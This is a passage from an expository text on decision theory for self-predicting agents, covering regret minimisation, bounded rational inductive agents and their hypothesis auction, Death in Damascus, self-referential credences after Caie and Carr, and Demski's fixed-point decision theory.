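Suppose the agent takes *a*<sub>1</sub> with probability *q*, and a separate run of the agent, with its own coin tosses, determines what *a*<sub>1</sub> pays. (The calculation that follows is an addition, and does not come from Oesterheld and colleagues.) The agent takes *a*<sub>0</sub> with probability 1 − *q* and gets 1/2. It takes *a*<sub>1</sub> with probability *q*, and then gets 1 if the other run takes *a*<sub>0</sub>, which happens with probability 1 − *q*. Its average payoff is therefore

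(1 − *q*)/2 + *q*(1 − *q*).

This is highest at *q* = 1/4, where it equals 0.375 + 0.1875 = 0.5625. The agent therefore gets a little more by tossing a coin than by taking the safe 1/2.

But an agent that compares the two options won't stay at *q* = 1/4. At that point *a*<sub>1</sub> pays 0.75 on average and *a*<sub>0</sub> pays 0.5, so the agent has a reason to take *a*<sub>1</sub> more often. The two options are equally good only when 1 − *q* = 1/2. At *q* = 1/2 the agent has no reason to change, and it earns 0.5, the same as it would by always taking *a*<sub>0</sub>.

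| Probability of taking *a*<sub>1</sub> | Average payoff | Payoff of the better option, with the other run unchanged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1/4 | 0.5625 | 0.75 | 0.1875 |
| 1/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The policy with the highest payoff is not the one with the smallest difference. Which of the two should a learning agent aim for?

### Regret or reward

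Much of learning theory is about minimising regret. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by following the best of some set of fixed strategies, assuming that doing so would not have changed the payoffs on offer. On this view, a good learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero.

A deterministic agent can't avoid regret on this offer. If it takes *a*<sub>0</sub> on a fraction *f* of days, it earns *f*/2 a day. Always taking *a*<sub>1</sub> would seem to have earned *f* a day, and always taking *a*<sub>0</sub> would have earned 1/2. The regret is smallest at *f* = 1/2, where it is 1/4 a day. An agent that minimised regret would earn 0.25 a day, half of what it would earn by always taking *a*<sub>0</sub>.

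With randomness, regret can go to zero, but Oesterheld and colleagues show that this may be the wrong goal. Their example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor rewards the agent for being likely to leave some money behind. Let *p* be the probability that the agent takes the modest option. That option pays 1/4 + *p*/2, and the greedy option always pays *p*/4 more. Always taking the modest option earns 0.75 with a regret of 0.25, because the greedy option would have paid 1, while always taking the greedy option earns 0.25 with no regret. Regret is *p*<sup>2</sup>/4 and the average reward rises with *p*, so minimising regret means choosing the policy that earns the least.

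Learning theorists had noticed this weakness before. In *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) point out that regret compares the player's losses with those from a different sequence of actions, but assumes the opponent still reacts to the original sequence. A player could therefore get a low regret by provoking the opponent into making every option equally bad. They also describe an opponent that runs a copy of EXP3, a popular learning algorithm, and sets each action's loss equal to the probability that EXP3 gives it. Against this opponent, EXP3 drifts towards choosing uniformly and keeps losing at a steady rate. A player that stuck to one action would lose hardly anything per round, because the copy would record losses from that action and shift probability to the others.

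Policy regret, the proposed replacement, compares what the player earned with what a fixed action would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that action all along. No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every opponent. Suppose the opponent punishes the player forever for opening with *y*, and the player has some chance of doing so. The player's ordinary regret is zero, but its policy regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If the opponent remembers only the last few moves, the player can do better by repeating each action for longer than the opponent's memory and judging the action by its average result. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) still treats policy regret as the natural standard against opponents that adapt.

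Many practical learners end up at the point of indifference even though nobody chose it as a goal. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, Bell, Linsefors and colleagues study agents that keep a running estimate of each action's value and increasingly take the action with the highest estimate. They prove that if such an agent explores enough and its estimates become accurate, it can settle only on a ratifiable policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In the offer with a separate run, only *q* = 1/2 is ratifiable, so these agents can't settle on the better *q* = 1/4. In one version of Newcomb's problem, they can settle only on a policy that earns 5, although another policy earns 10.

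Agents also don't always settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to show that a ratifiable policy exists whenever payoffs vary continuously with the policy. But an agent that almost always takes the action it rates highest, and otherwise explores, never chooses between two actions with equal probability. If only an even mixture is ratifiable, its policy never stops changing. Bell and colleagues give self-driving cars as a practical example. A trial in which a car drives carefully on random days may favour careful driving, but once other drivers know that the cars are always careful, they may start cutting in front of them.

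### Promises instead of comparisons

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer drop the comparison with untaken options. Their bounded rational inductive agent (BRIA) faces a finite set of options each day, takes one, and sees a reward between 0 and 1. The theory doesn't specify what reward the other options would have given, or even assume that they would have given a definite one. The agent tries to get a high reward today and ignores the effect on later days.

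Each day the agent also outputs an estimate of the reward it is about to get. It has a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. Like the agent, each hypothesis outputs an option and a number, which are its recommendation and the reward it promises the agent for following it. A BRIA has to meet two requirements.

1. **No overestimation.** Add up the agent's estimates minus its rewards over the first *T* days and divide by *T*. In the limit, as *T* grows, the result must not be above zero.
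2. **Coverage.** A hypothesis outpromises the agent on any day when its promise is higher than the agent's estimate. If this happens on only finitely many days, nothing more is needed. Otherwise the agent must have tested the hypothesis, by taking the option it recommended on certain days. The hypothesis's record is the sum, over those test days, of the reward minus the promise. On the days when the hypothesis outpromises the agent, this record must fall towards minus infinity.

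Either requirement is easy to meet alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, whatever it chooses, and if an agent always estimates 1, no hypothesis can promise more than its estimate. An agent that meets both requirements must earn what its reliable hypotheses promise.

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, one hypothesis recommends *a*<sub>0</sub> and estimates its reward at 1/2. This estimate is always exactly right, so the hypothesis's record is 0 on any set of tests. Its estimate can therefore exceed the agent's only finitely often, and from some day on the agent's estimate is at least 1/2. Because the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also be at least 1/2 in the limit. Taking *a*<sub>1</sub> always gives this agent 0, so the share of days on which it takes *a*<sub>0</sub> must approach 100%. The argument doesn't require a value for *a*<sub>1</sub>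 on the days when the agent takes *a*<sub>0</sub>.

If the agent ignored promises and followed whichever hypothesis had brought the highest rewards, it could favour the worse hypothesis. Suppose the options are numbers and the agent receives the number it picks. One hypothesis recommends the largest number, and the other recommends the smallest number above 1/2, if there is one. If the agent happens to test the first on days when the best option is 0.4, and the second on days when the options are 0.6 and 0.9, the second looks better because it earns 0.6 and the first earns only 0.4. Promises correct for this because the first hypothesis can promise 0.4 on the poor days and 0.9 on the good ones, and keep both promises.

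### The auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by running a daily auction among the hypotheses. Each hypothesis has an account that starts empty. It bids its promise or its account balance, whichever is smaller. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the winning bid as its own estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis then gets a small allowance, which is 1/(*n* × *i*<sup>2</sup>) for hypothesis number *i* on day *n*.

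Here are the first eight days of the offer with just two hypotheses. Hypothesis 1, the boaster, recommends *a*<sub>1</sub> and promises a payoff of 1. Hypothesis 2 recommends *a*<sub>0</sub> and promises a payoff of 1/2.

| Day | Boaster's bid | Other bid | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | *a*<sub>1</sub> (by a tie-break) | 0 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.25 | *a*<sub>1</sub> | 0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.38 | *a*<sub>1</sub> | 0 |
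| 4 | 0.33 | 0.46 | *a*<sub>0</sub> | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.50 | *a*<sub>1</sub> | 0 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.50 | *a*<sub>0</sub> | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.37 | 0.50 | *a*<sub>0</sub> | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.50 | *a*<sub>1</sub> | 0 |

Every time the boaster wins, it loses its whole bid and has to save up allowances until it can bid more than 0.5 again. This takes longer as the allowances shrink. The boaster next wins on days 13, 22, 36, 60 and 99, for a total of 10 wins in the first 100 days, and it wins only 14 times in the first 1,000. Over those 1,000 days, the agent earns an average of 0.493 a day. The other hypothesis pays 0.5 and gets 0.5 back, so it never runs short.

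Each hypothesis must receive an unlimited total allowance over time, so that a good one can recover from an unlucky start. But the amount handed out per day must shrink to zero, so that the limit on the agent's average overestimate does too. The agent's total overestimate can't exceed the total allowance, because an account that has once been positive never becomes negative. With the schedule above, the allowances for all hypotheses total at most about 12.3 over 1,000 days, so the estimates exceed the rewards by at most about 0.012 a day on average.

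Coverage also follows from how the accounts work. If a hypothesis promises more than the winning bid, its account must be too small to back the promise. It must therefore have lost nearly all its allowances in tests. Its total allowance grows without limit, so its losses do too.

A logical inductor can test a new trader by letting it place bets so small that they hardly move the prices. As Oesterheld explained on the podcast AXRP (2023), a decision doesn't allow such small tests, so the agent has to explore by acting on advice it doesn't yet trust. In return, the auction takes very little computation, because it only requires finding the largest number in a list, with no search for a fixed point.

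### What the theorems guarantee

The paper's first theorem is that the auction produces a BRIA for any list of hypotheses that a program can write out, whatever decisions the agent faces. If the hypotheses all run in time proportional to *g*(*t*) on day *t*, the agent needs only *g*(*t*) multiplied by a factor that can grow as slowly as the designer likes, as long as the factor is quick to compute.

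An agent of this kind must have more computing time than the hypotheses it judges. Otherwise, some hypothesis on the list could calculate the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and promise a payoff of 1. That hypothesis would promise more than the agent's own estimate whenever the estimate was below 1, but the agent would never take the recommended option and so would never test the hypothesis. The proof requires only that the agent keeps facing days with at least two options and an estimate below 1.

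By the third theorem, if a fast program can pick out an option each day that pays at least *L*<sub>t</sub> when the agent takes it, the agent's average reward is, in the limit, at least the average of *L*<sub>t</sub>. The argument is the same as for *a*<sub>0</sub>. A BRIA that faces the $5 and the $10 every day therefore eventually takes the $10 almost every day, which solves the problem of the rich trader whose false price nobody could test. Similarly, a buyer who can always refuse the seller's boxes will not lose money to her in the long run.

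In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, one box holds $1,000, and a second holds $1,000,000 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take only the second box, and nothing otherwise. If the predictor is always right, the agent gets $1,000,000 whenever it takes only the second box, so a BRIA learns to do that. It generally agrees with evidential decision theory in such cases. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that both causal and evidential decision theory misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. A BRIA doesn't represent that structure and learns only from the rewards it receives.

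The theorem doesn't guarantee the reward an agent could earn by randomising. In the offer with a separate run, it guarantees 0.5, while taking *a*<sub>1</sub> at random on a quarter of days would earn 0.5625 on average. An agent that randomised this way would violate the coverage requirement, provided it chose its test days before seeing the results. Its estimates could average at most 0.5625, so a hypothesis that recommended *a*<sub>1</sub> and promised 0.7 would keep outpromising it. In tests, *a*<sub>1</sub> would pay 0.75 on average, which is more than the hypothesis promised. The BRIA criterion avoids the worst results of minimising regret, but it isn't equivalent to maximising reward over all random policies.

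A fourth theorem covers payoffs that only look random. Suppose that on day *t* the agent can either take a sure amount *x*<sub>t</sub> or bet on the 2<sup>*t*</sup>-th binary digit of π and receive the digit as its payoff. Consider a hypothesis that always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent can't predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average in the tests, so the record rises by about 0.01 per test and the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often. The same holds for 0.499 and any other promise below 0.5. The agent therefore learns to bet when *x*<sub>t</sub> is below 1/2 and to take the sure amount when it is above. The digits must be unpredictable to the agent itself, not just to its slower hypotheses, because the agent picks the test days and could otherwise pick unrepresentative ones.

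### Two such agents in a game

When two BRIAs play each other, each one's payoff depends partly on the other's choice. In the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. (Dividing by 3 brings these payoffs into the required range.) Defecting guarantees at least 1, so a BRIA whose list includes the simplest hypotheses averages at least 1 in the long run.

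By the fifth theorem, for any pattern of joint play that gives each player more than it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action, there are two BRIAs whose play comes arbitrarily close to that pattern. Economists call results of this form folk theorems. To get cooperation, suppose both agents always estimate 1.9, and on 98% of days they cooperate and test nothing. On 1% of days, chosen at random, the first agent tests hypotheses that predict a reward above 1.9, while the second defects. On another 1% they swap roles. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 3 then gets 1 in every test, so its record falls without limit. Both agents earn about 2 a day and satisfy the criterion.

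Oesterheld and colleagues count this cooperation in the theory's favour, because agents that minimise regret necessarily learn to defect in this game. A BRIA cares only about today's reward, so it doesn't cooperate for fear of later punishment, as players do in the folk theorem for repeated games.

But the theorem also allows much less attractive results. If the first player defects on 40% of days while the second always cooperates, the first averages 2.4 and the second 1.2. Both averages are above 1, so two BRIAs could also settle near this pattern. The criterion therefore excludes very little in games, and the construction above works only because someone has coordinated both agents' test days.

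The outcome without such an arrangement is less clear. Oesterheld told AXRP that a BRIA playing an exact copy of itself learns to cooperate, because any hypothesis that wins by recommending defection also wins in the copy's auction, so both sides defect and it gets only 1. If hypotheses can act on something the copy doesn't share, such as a random bit, they can defect on days when the other side cooperates, and cooperation breaks down. In his experiments with fairly simple hypotheses, the agents generally learned to defect. He suggested letting hypotheses ask for tests at times that match across the two auctions, but was still unsure whether cooperation can arise without fine-tuning.

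### Slow learning and short plans

All these results hold only in the limit, as do those for logical inductors. Oesterheld and colleagues reply that no theory could tell an agent how to make the best use of ten hours of computing on an arbitrary problem, so they require only that the agent learn. In the interview Oesterheld added that how fast the agent learns depends on how soon the right hypothesis gets money and how much bad ones get in the meantime. Stuart Russell, in his theory of bounded optimality, instead asks which program would do best on a given machine. The agent's designer, rather than the agent, then has to find that program and may run into the same paradoxes.

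A BRIA also never stops making mistakes. It keeps following the hypothesis that overstates its rewards, though less and less often. If a hypothesis recommends a disastrous action and predicts a high reward for it, the agent will eventually try it, and the theory has no way to exempt actions that are too dangerous to test.

A BRIA considers only today's reward, so it takes a blue box that gives a high reward today even if doing so lowers rewards for the next thousand days. This restriction is a design choice, and others have tried to relax it. One could treat a whole sequence of actions as a single decision, or pay the winner of each auction a share of later rewards as they arrive. Oesterheld expected the second method to work in general, although a hypothesis with a good plan must bid less because a worse one may outbid it halfway through the plan.

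*The Hyena problem in long-term planning*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, considers letting a bidder buy a whole plan. For example, an action on day 1 might lead to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3, 15 for heads and 5 for tails. The plan is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder would pay up to 10. If the bidder has to sell to anyone who offers more than it paid, a "hyena" can wait for the toss and buy the plan for just over 10 only if the coin lands heads. The first bidder then gets about 10 for heads and 5 for tails, an average of 7.5, so an alternative worth 8 would win the auction on day 1. If owners never have to sell, a rich bidder can buy up long plans cheaply and use the income to keep better bidders out. Bids that depend on the coin would stop the hyena, but every bidder would then have to keep track of facts that matter only for defending its plan.

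Auctions of this kind predate the theory, and *Market-based Architectures in RL and Beyond* traces them to John Holland's "bucket brigade", in which simple rules bid for the right to act. *Economy of Minds* (2026) applies the same payment scheme to agents built from language models, which buy control of a task from one another. It proves that, in recurring situations, agents that bid more than they earn go bankrupt and the surviving bids move towards the value of the best specialist. The proof assumes that the distribution of payoffs in each situation stays the same over time. This assumption fails when payoffs change with the agent's own probabilities, as they do when a separate run determines the payoff of *a*<sub>1</sub>.

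## Beliefs that affect whether they are true

In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, played against a separate run of the agent, the value of *a*<sub>1</sub> depends on how likely the agent is to take it. To compare the two options, the agent therefore needs a probability for its own choice before it chooses. Several philosophers deny that a rational agent can have such a probability. If they are right, conditioning on one's own action is also a problem, because it requires dividing by that probability.

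### Can an agent predict its own choice?

Isaac Levi's slogan was that deliberation crowds out prediction. His main argument, as Hájek reconstructs it in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, goes roughly like this:

1. In some decisions, the principles of rational choice rule out an option that is available to the agent. Otherwise they would be empty.
2. Suppose that an agent facing such a decision has probabilities for its options. It must then be certain that it will choose rationally.
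3. So it is certain that it will not take any option that the principles rule out.
4. An option is available to an agent only if the agent has not ruled out taking it.
5. So the principles rule out no available option, which contradicts line 1.

Hájek rejects line 2, because a rational agent can have good reason to doubt its own rationality. He also denies that line 3 follows, because an agent may be certain that it will choose rationally without having worked out which option is rational. The agent is then logically uncertain about its own output, and it deliberates to remove that uncertainty.

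On line 4, Hájek points out that someone who is certain to order the red wine can still order the white. That is true, but an agent that can order the white may not know what it would be worth, which was the difficulty with the untaken $10.

Wolfgang Spohn argues that if an agent's probabilities are the odds at which it will bet, then a probability for one of its own acts should show up in the bets it accepts on that act. Suppose an agent values a glass of red wine at $5.00 and a glass of white at $4.80. It will accept a bet that costs 60 cents and returns 90 cents if it orders white, because it can then order white and end up with the equivalent of $5.10. It will refuse a bet that costs 10 cents and returns 20 cents if it orders white, because ordering white would then bring only $4.90. For an ordinary event, accepting the first bet would imply a probability of at least 2/3, and refusing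 the second would imply a probability of at most 1/2. Here the agent's decisions depend only on the size of the gain, so Spohn concludes that it has no probability for ordering white.

Hájek replies that probabilities are not betting odds, because betting on an event can change its chance of happening. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but he would be much less confident if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so.

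Spohn also argues that an agent's probabilities for its own acts play no role in its decision, since it takes the act it likes best, however probable that act is. Hájek replies that evidential decision theory does use these probabilities, and that causal decision theory does too whenever the agent's choice is correlated with the state of the world. Besides, an agent could have such probabilities without using them to decide. Huw Price, who once defended Levi's slogan, has moved towards this view and suggests that the probabilities exist during deliberation but are "muted".

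Forbidding an agent to assign probabilities to its own choices would also rule out probabilities for other things. If an agent believes that its twin will choose as it does, any probability for the twin's choice is also a probability for its own, so it could have neither. Or suppose the agent studies someone's decision, forms a probability for what that person will do, and then discovers that it is that person. It would have to discard a good estimate. An agent surrounded by copies and predictors would have to do without probabilities for much of its world.

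### Death in Damascus

In a story that Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced into decision theory in 1978, a traveller must spend tomorrow in either Damascus or Aleppo. Death has predicted which, and is already waiting there. If the traveller assigns probability *q* to going to Aleppo, and Death's predictions are always right, then *q* is also the probability that Death is in Aleppo. On a causal view the traveller can't change where Death is, so if survival counts as 1 and death as 0, Aleppo is worth 1 − *q* and Damascus is worth *q*. The value of going to either city therefore falls as the traveller becomes more confident of going there.

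Arbital's *Death in Damascus* describes what happens if the traveller revises their beliefs all at once. The traveller feels an impulse to go to Aleppo, infers that Aleppo is fatal, feels an impulse to stay in Damascus, infers that Damascus is fatal, and so on without end. The same thing happened with the ticket that paid 1 − *v*, where the guesses jumped back and forth across the correct answer.

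In Brian Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent revises its probabilities in smaller steps. It raises its probability for each option that is worth more than its present state of indecision, then recalculates. One rule of this kind adds the excess to the option's probability and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If *q* starts at 0.8, Aleppo is worth 0.2, Damascus is worth 0.8, and the state of indecision is worth 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. Damascus is worth 0.48 more than this, so its probability rises from 0.2 to 0.68/1.48, or about 0.46, and *q* falls to 0.54. The next two steps take *q* to 0.52 and 0.51. It settles at 1/2, where the cities are equally good and the traveller has no reason to revise further.

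A principle from the philosopher James Joyce, which *Making equilibrium CDT into FDT in one+ easy step* quotes, rules out stopping at the first step and staying in Damascus. It says that an agent should act on its valuations only if they take into account all the freely available evidence about what its acts would cause. The traveller's own leaning is such evidence, so the traveller should take it into account before acting.

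Deliberation here consists of revising a prediction, so it does not crowd out prediction. The result agrees with that of matching pennies, the game that the traveller and Death are playing. Skyrms used the same model to derive several of game theory's equilibria from the assumption that players maximise expected utility.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that Skyrms's model ends with the traveller giving the two cities equal probabilities, but doesn't explain how the traveller then picks one. *Dicing with death* suggests that something other than deliberation must break the tie. If Death can also predict how the tie will be broken, the traveller is certain to die, even though the causal calculation gives a 1/2 chance of survival in each city.

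Arif Ahmed made the problem worse by letting the traveller pay a small fee to have a coin that Death can't predict choose the city. Half of the travellers who pay survive, while all the others die. At *q* = 1/2, however, the causal traveller values each city at 1/2 and the coin at 1/2 minus the fee. *Dicing with death* finds only one equilibrium, in which the traveller is exactly undecided between the cities and certain not to use the coin. An agent at a fixed point therefore has consistent beliefs about itself, but its causal valuation can still be a poor guide to who survives.

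### Accuracy against coherence

The traveller's beliefs affected which city looked better. An agent's belief can also affect whether that belief is true, and then it is less clear what makes it rational. Philosophers call a degree of belief a credence, and one popular argument that credences should obey the probability axioms appeals to accuracy. Joyce proved in 1998 that for any set of credences that breaks the axioms, there is a set that obeys them and is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

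In *Rational Probabilistic Incoherence* (2013), Michael Caie argued that self-reference breaks this argument. Let B be a sentence of the same form as the 0.3 sentence, true exactly when the agent's credence in B is below 0.5. We measure inaccuracy by squared error, which adds up the squared distance of each credence from 1 if its sentence is true and from 0 if it is false.

| Credence in B | Credence in not-B | B is then | Squared error |
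|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | false | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | false | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | true | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

No coherent pair has an error below 0.5. If the credence in B is *c* and the credence in not-B is 1 − *c*, the error is 2*c*<sup>2</sup> when *c* is 0.5 or more, and 2(1 − *c*)<sup>2</sup> when it is less. The pair with the lowest error is 0.5 in B and 1 in not-B, which is incoherent because it sums to 1.5. Caie concluded that a rational agent may have to break the probability axioms.

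This is consistent with Joyce's theorem, as the last row of the table shows. If B is false, the coherent pair, 0.25 and 0.75, has an error of 0.125 and Caie's pair has an error of 0.25. If B is true, the errors are 1.125 and 1.25. The coherent pair is closer to the truth either way, as the theorem requires. But an agent that adopts it makes B true and gets an error of 1.125, while an agent that adopts Caie's pair makes B false and gets 0.25. The results differ because Joyce's comparison includes the scores that credences would get in worlds where nobody holds them, while Caie counts only the score that the agent would receive.

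Such cases can also involve ordinary sentences. Campbell-Moore adapts an example from Hilary Greaves in which an insecure boss will promote Alice only if she is less than 50% confident of being promoted, and Alice can't fake her level of confidence.

### Matching the world or moulding it

Carr, in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*, accepts Caie's account of what it would mean to aim at accuracy, and concludes that rational belief does not aim at it. Her main example is a version of the handstand in which the chance of success equals the agent's confidence. If the agent has credence *c*, the handstand succeeds with chance *c*, and the expected squared error is

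*c*(1 − *c*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *c*)*c*<sup>2</sup> = *c*(1 − *c*).

This is 0.25 at *c* = 0.5 and falls to 0 at *c* = 0 and *c* = 1. An agent that aims at accuracy must therefore be certain of success or certain of failure, and it doesn't matter which. Carr finds it hard to believe that one body of evidence could support both kinds of certainty and nothing in between. The teacher's statement favours neither outcome, and the agent might have learned from experience that it stays unsure in situations like this. She thinks belief should match the world, but an agent that picks a credence to make it come true changes the world to match its belief.

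Joyce tried to keep both ideas by judging the act of adopting a belief separately from the resulting state of mind. A causal decision theorist can advise you to swallow a pill that will make you take only one box in Newcomb's problem, and still call the later choice irrational. Likewise, adopting Caie's pair might be a good act that results in a bad state of mind. Carr replies that this distinction doesn't help with the handstand, because certainty of success is a coherent state of mind. Any fault would have to lie in how the agent became certain, but an agent aiming for accuracy should take that step.

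Carr admits that her own position raises a problem. If rational agents should ignore the effects of their beliefs, then Joyce's comparison is the right one, but it no longer follows from the idea that beliefs should be close to the truth. Carr leaves it to defenders of the accuracy argument to explain why an agent's credences should be faulted because others are more accurate given the facts as they are, if those others would not have been more accurate had the agent held them.

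Campbell-Moore objects to the consequences of Caie's criterion. Under squared error, the best credences for B and for "B or 0 = 1" are 0.5 and 0, although the two sentences are trivially equivalent. The agent also misjudges itself, since it gives credence 0.5 to B, which is equivalent to the false statement that its credence in B is below 0.5. This is awkward for Caie, who had also defended incoherence because it lets an agent know its own credences. If credences may be any number, the best credence is −0.25 for a sentence that is true exactly when the agent's credence in it lies between −0.25 and 0.5.

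The verdicts also depend on how one measures error. Let D be true exactly when the agent's credence in D is at most 0.5, or is at most 0.6 while its credence in not-D is at least 0.2. Credences of 0.6 in D and 0.2 in not-D make D true, and their squared error is 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.2. Credences of 0.5 and 0 also make D true, but their squared error is 0.25. With plain distances, the totals are 0.6 and 0.5, so the second pair has the smaller error. Joyce's argument avoids this problem because a wide range of measures all lead to the probability axioms. Campbell-Moore recommends that an agent use its current credences to judge possible ones, without supposing that it adopts the ones it is judging.

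Caie himself later raised broader problems, in *A Problem for Credal Consequentialism*, for the view that agents should choose credences by expected accuracy. Such agents take what he calls epistemic bribes. If becoming certain of one falsehood would get an agent the answers to a hundred other questions, it becomes certain of the falsehood. Caie is not sure that this refutes the view. He worries more that an agent often can't conceive of all the ways in which accuracy might depend on its credences. Its expected accuracies are then undefined, and the view either permits every credence, forbids every credence or gives no verdict.

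Another response is to deny that sentences like B have a rational credence. Schechter's *A Liar-Like Paradox for Rational Reflection Principles* derives a contradiction from few assumptions. Let L be equivalent to "the rational credence in L is 0". For any sentence A, it seems irrational to give any credence to "A is true, and the rational credence in A is 0". If A is L, this conjunction is equivalent to "L and L", so the rational credence in L is 0. That is equivalent to L, so we have proved L, and a proved sentence should not get credence 0. The reflective agent of Christiano and his co-authors avoids this contradiction because its theory can't prove that it gives L probability 0. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that a rational agent should suspend judgement on such sentences, and Campbell-Moore, in *Indeterminate Truth and Credences*, looks for indeterminate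 states of belief that do not undermine themselves. Neither approach suits an agent that must put a number on the sentence in order to act.

### Choosing among fixed points

No exact credence in B is correct, whereas in the handstand case every credence matches the chance it produces. *FixDT* (Demski, 2023) proposes that in cases like the handstand the agent should choose the belief whose consequences it likes best. Garrabrant came up with the name, which is short for fixed-point decision theory.

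An ordinary agent starts with a probability distribution. A FixDT agent starts with a function *f* from probability distributions to probability distributions, where *f*(*p*) describes what would happen if the agent believed *p*. (The formulas on the tickets were functions of this kind for a single number.) If the agent thinks its beliefs have no effect on some matter, *f* gives the same answer about it for every *p*, which amounts to an ordinary prior. The agent then settles on a *p* that meets two conditions:

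- *p* is a fixed point of *f*, so *p* = *f*(*p*);
- no other fixed point of *f* has a higher expected utility.

Demski requires *f* to be continuous, so that Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point. He regards this requirement as a limit on the agent's self-knowledge. It smooths out B in the same way as making the machine read the estimate imprecisely.

The theory also doesn't need a separate category of actions. Suppose a robot's motor contains a chip that reads the robot's probability that the motor will turn on, and turns it on or leaves it off based on that probability. "The motor turns on" is then another sentence whose truth depends on the robot's beliefs, and the robot acts by settling on a fixed point. If the chip turns the motor on with exactly the probability it reads, every value from 0 to 1 is a fixed point, and choosing the best one is the same as choosing the best action.

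Other agents can also respond to the robot's beliefs. If the robot thinks that another player's probability of cooperating is tied to its own, it can settle on a fixed point where both probabilities are high, somewhat as two FairBots do. Demski doubts that this achieves much more than evidential decision theory.

### A motor that obeys a forecast

A chip might do something other than copy. Let *v* be the robot's forecast that the motor will turn on, and consider three chips.

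| Probability that the motor turns on | Value at *v* = 0.9 | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|
| *v* | 0.9 | every value |
| 3*v*<sup>2</sup> − 2*v*<sup>3</sup> | 0.972 | 0, 1/2 and 1 |
| 2*v* − 3*v*<sup>2</sup> + 2*v*<sup>3</sup> | 0.828 | 0, 1/2 and 1 |

The second chip makes the probability that the motor turns on more extreme than the robot's forecast. If the robot forecasts 0.6, the probability is 0.65. If the robot adopts 0.65 as its next forecast, the probability becomes 0.72, then 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97 as it keeps updating. Forecasts that start at 0.4 fall towards 0 in the same way. The fixed points 0 and 1 are attracting, because forecasts near them move closer, and 1/2 is repelling, because forecasts near it move away. The third chip moves forecasts towards 1/2, which is its only attracting point. A forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.83, then 0.73, then 0.64.

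If the robot knows which of the three chips it has and wants the motor on, the differences between the chips don't matter. For each chip, 1 is a fixed point with the highest expected utility, so the robot forecasts 1 and the motor turns on. The differences matter when the robot has to find out what its chip does.

### What the learner never sees

Demski is pessimistic about this step. The robot can't observe *f*(*v*) itself, only whether the motor turned on after each forecast it made.

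Suppose the agent's hypotheses are functions like *f*, its overall belief is their weighted average, and its forecast each day is a fixed point of that average. The agent can then raise the weight of any hypothesis that pulled the forecast in the right direction. For example, if the forecast was 0.5 and the motor stayed off, a hypothesis that pulled the forecast down gains weight.

Now suppose the robot has the second chip and two hypotheses, one correct and one that maps every forecast *v* to *v*/2. As long as the false hypothesis has more than a fifth of the weight, the only fixed point of the weighted average is 0. The robot forecasts 0 and the motor stays off. Both hypotheses predicted exactly that, so their weights don't change, and the same thing happens the next day. The false hypothesis removes the good fixed point from the average, so the robot never makes the forecast that would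 show the hypothesis is false. The true hypothesis therefore gains no weight for correctly predicting what would happen at a forecast of 1.

As Demski notes, Garrabrant's rich trader kept the agent away from the $10 in much the same way. He considers the BRIA the best remedy for that problem, but he has no proposal for combining it with FixDT. One obstacle is that a BRIA tests a hypothesis by taking the option it recommends, but to test the claim that 1 is a fixed point, the robot would have to forecast 1 while most of its hypotheses conflict with that forecast.

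An agent may still be able to learn near attracting points. If the overall forecast is 0.9, the second chip turns the motor on 97% of the time, so hypotheses that push the forecast up gain weight, and the forecast moves towards 1. At the same forecast, the third chip turns the motor on only 83% of the time, so hypotheses that push the forecast down gain weight instead. Demski therefore expects that an agent could learn the attracting fixed points but not the repelling ones. This argument is informal, and even if it is right, such learning may not lead to good outcomes, because the attracting points can be much worse than the repelling ones.

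One possible fix is a chip that shifts the robot's forecast towards actions that are better for the robot before acting on that forecast. This would resemble active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which expectations of movement drive the movement and are skewed towards success. With this change, only the best actions would be fixed points, and they would be attracting. Demski objects that the chip would have to work out which actions are better, so it might as well make the whole decision. The result would be an ordinary agent that forms beliefs first and chooses afterwards.

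The other repair is to skew the beliefs. Demski imagines a news network that forecasts the number of bank runs each week. Its forecasts frighten depositors, so about 5% more runs occur than it predicted. If it forecasts 20, there are 21. If it honestly raises the next forecast to 21, there are about 22, and after ten weeks of this there are more than 32. If the network instead reports 10% fewer runs than its honest forecast of 20, it reports 18, about 19 occur, and the numbers start to fall. This works until viewers notice the policy and read 18 as 20, which brings the number of runs back to 21.

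### Is it still a belief?

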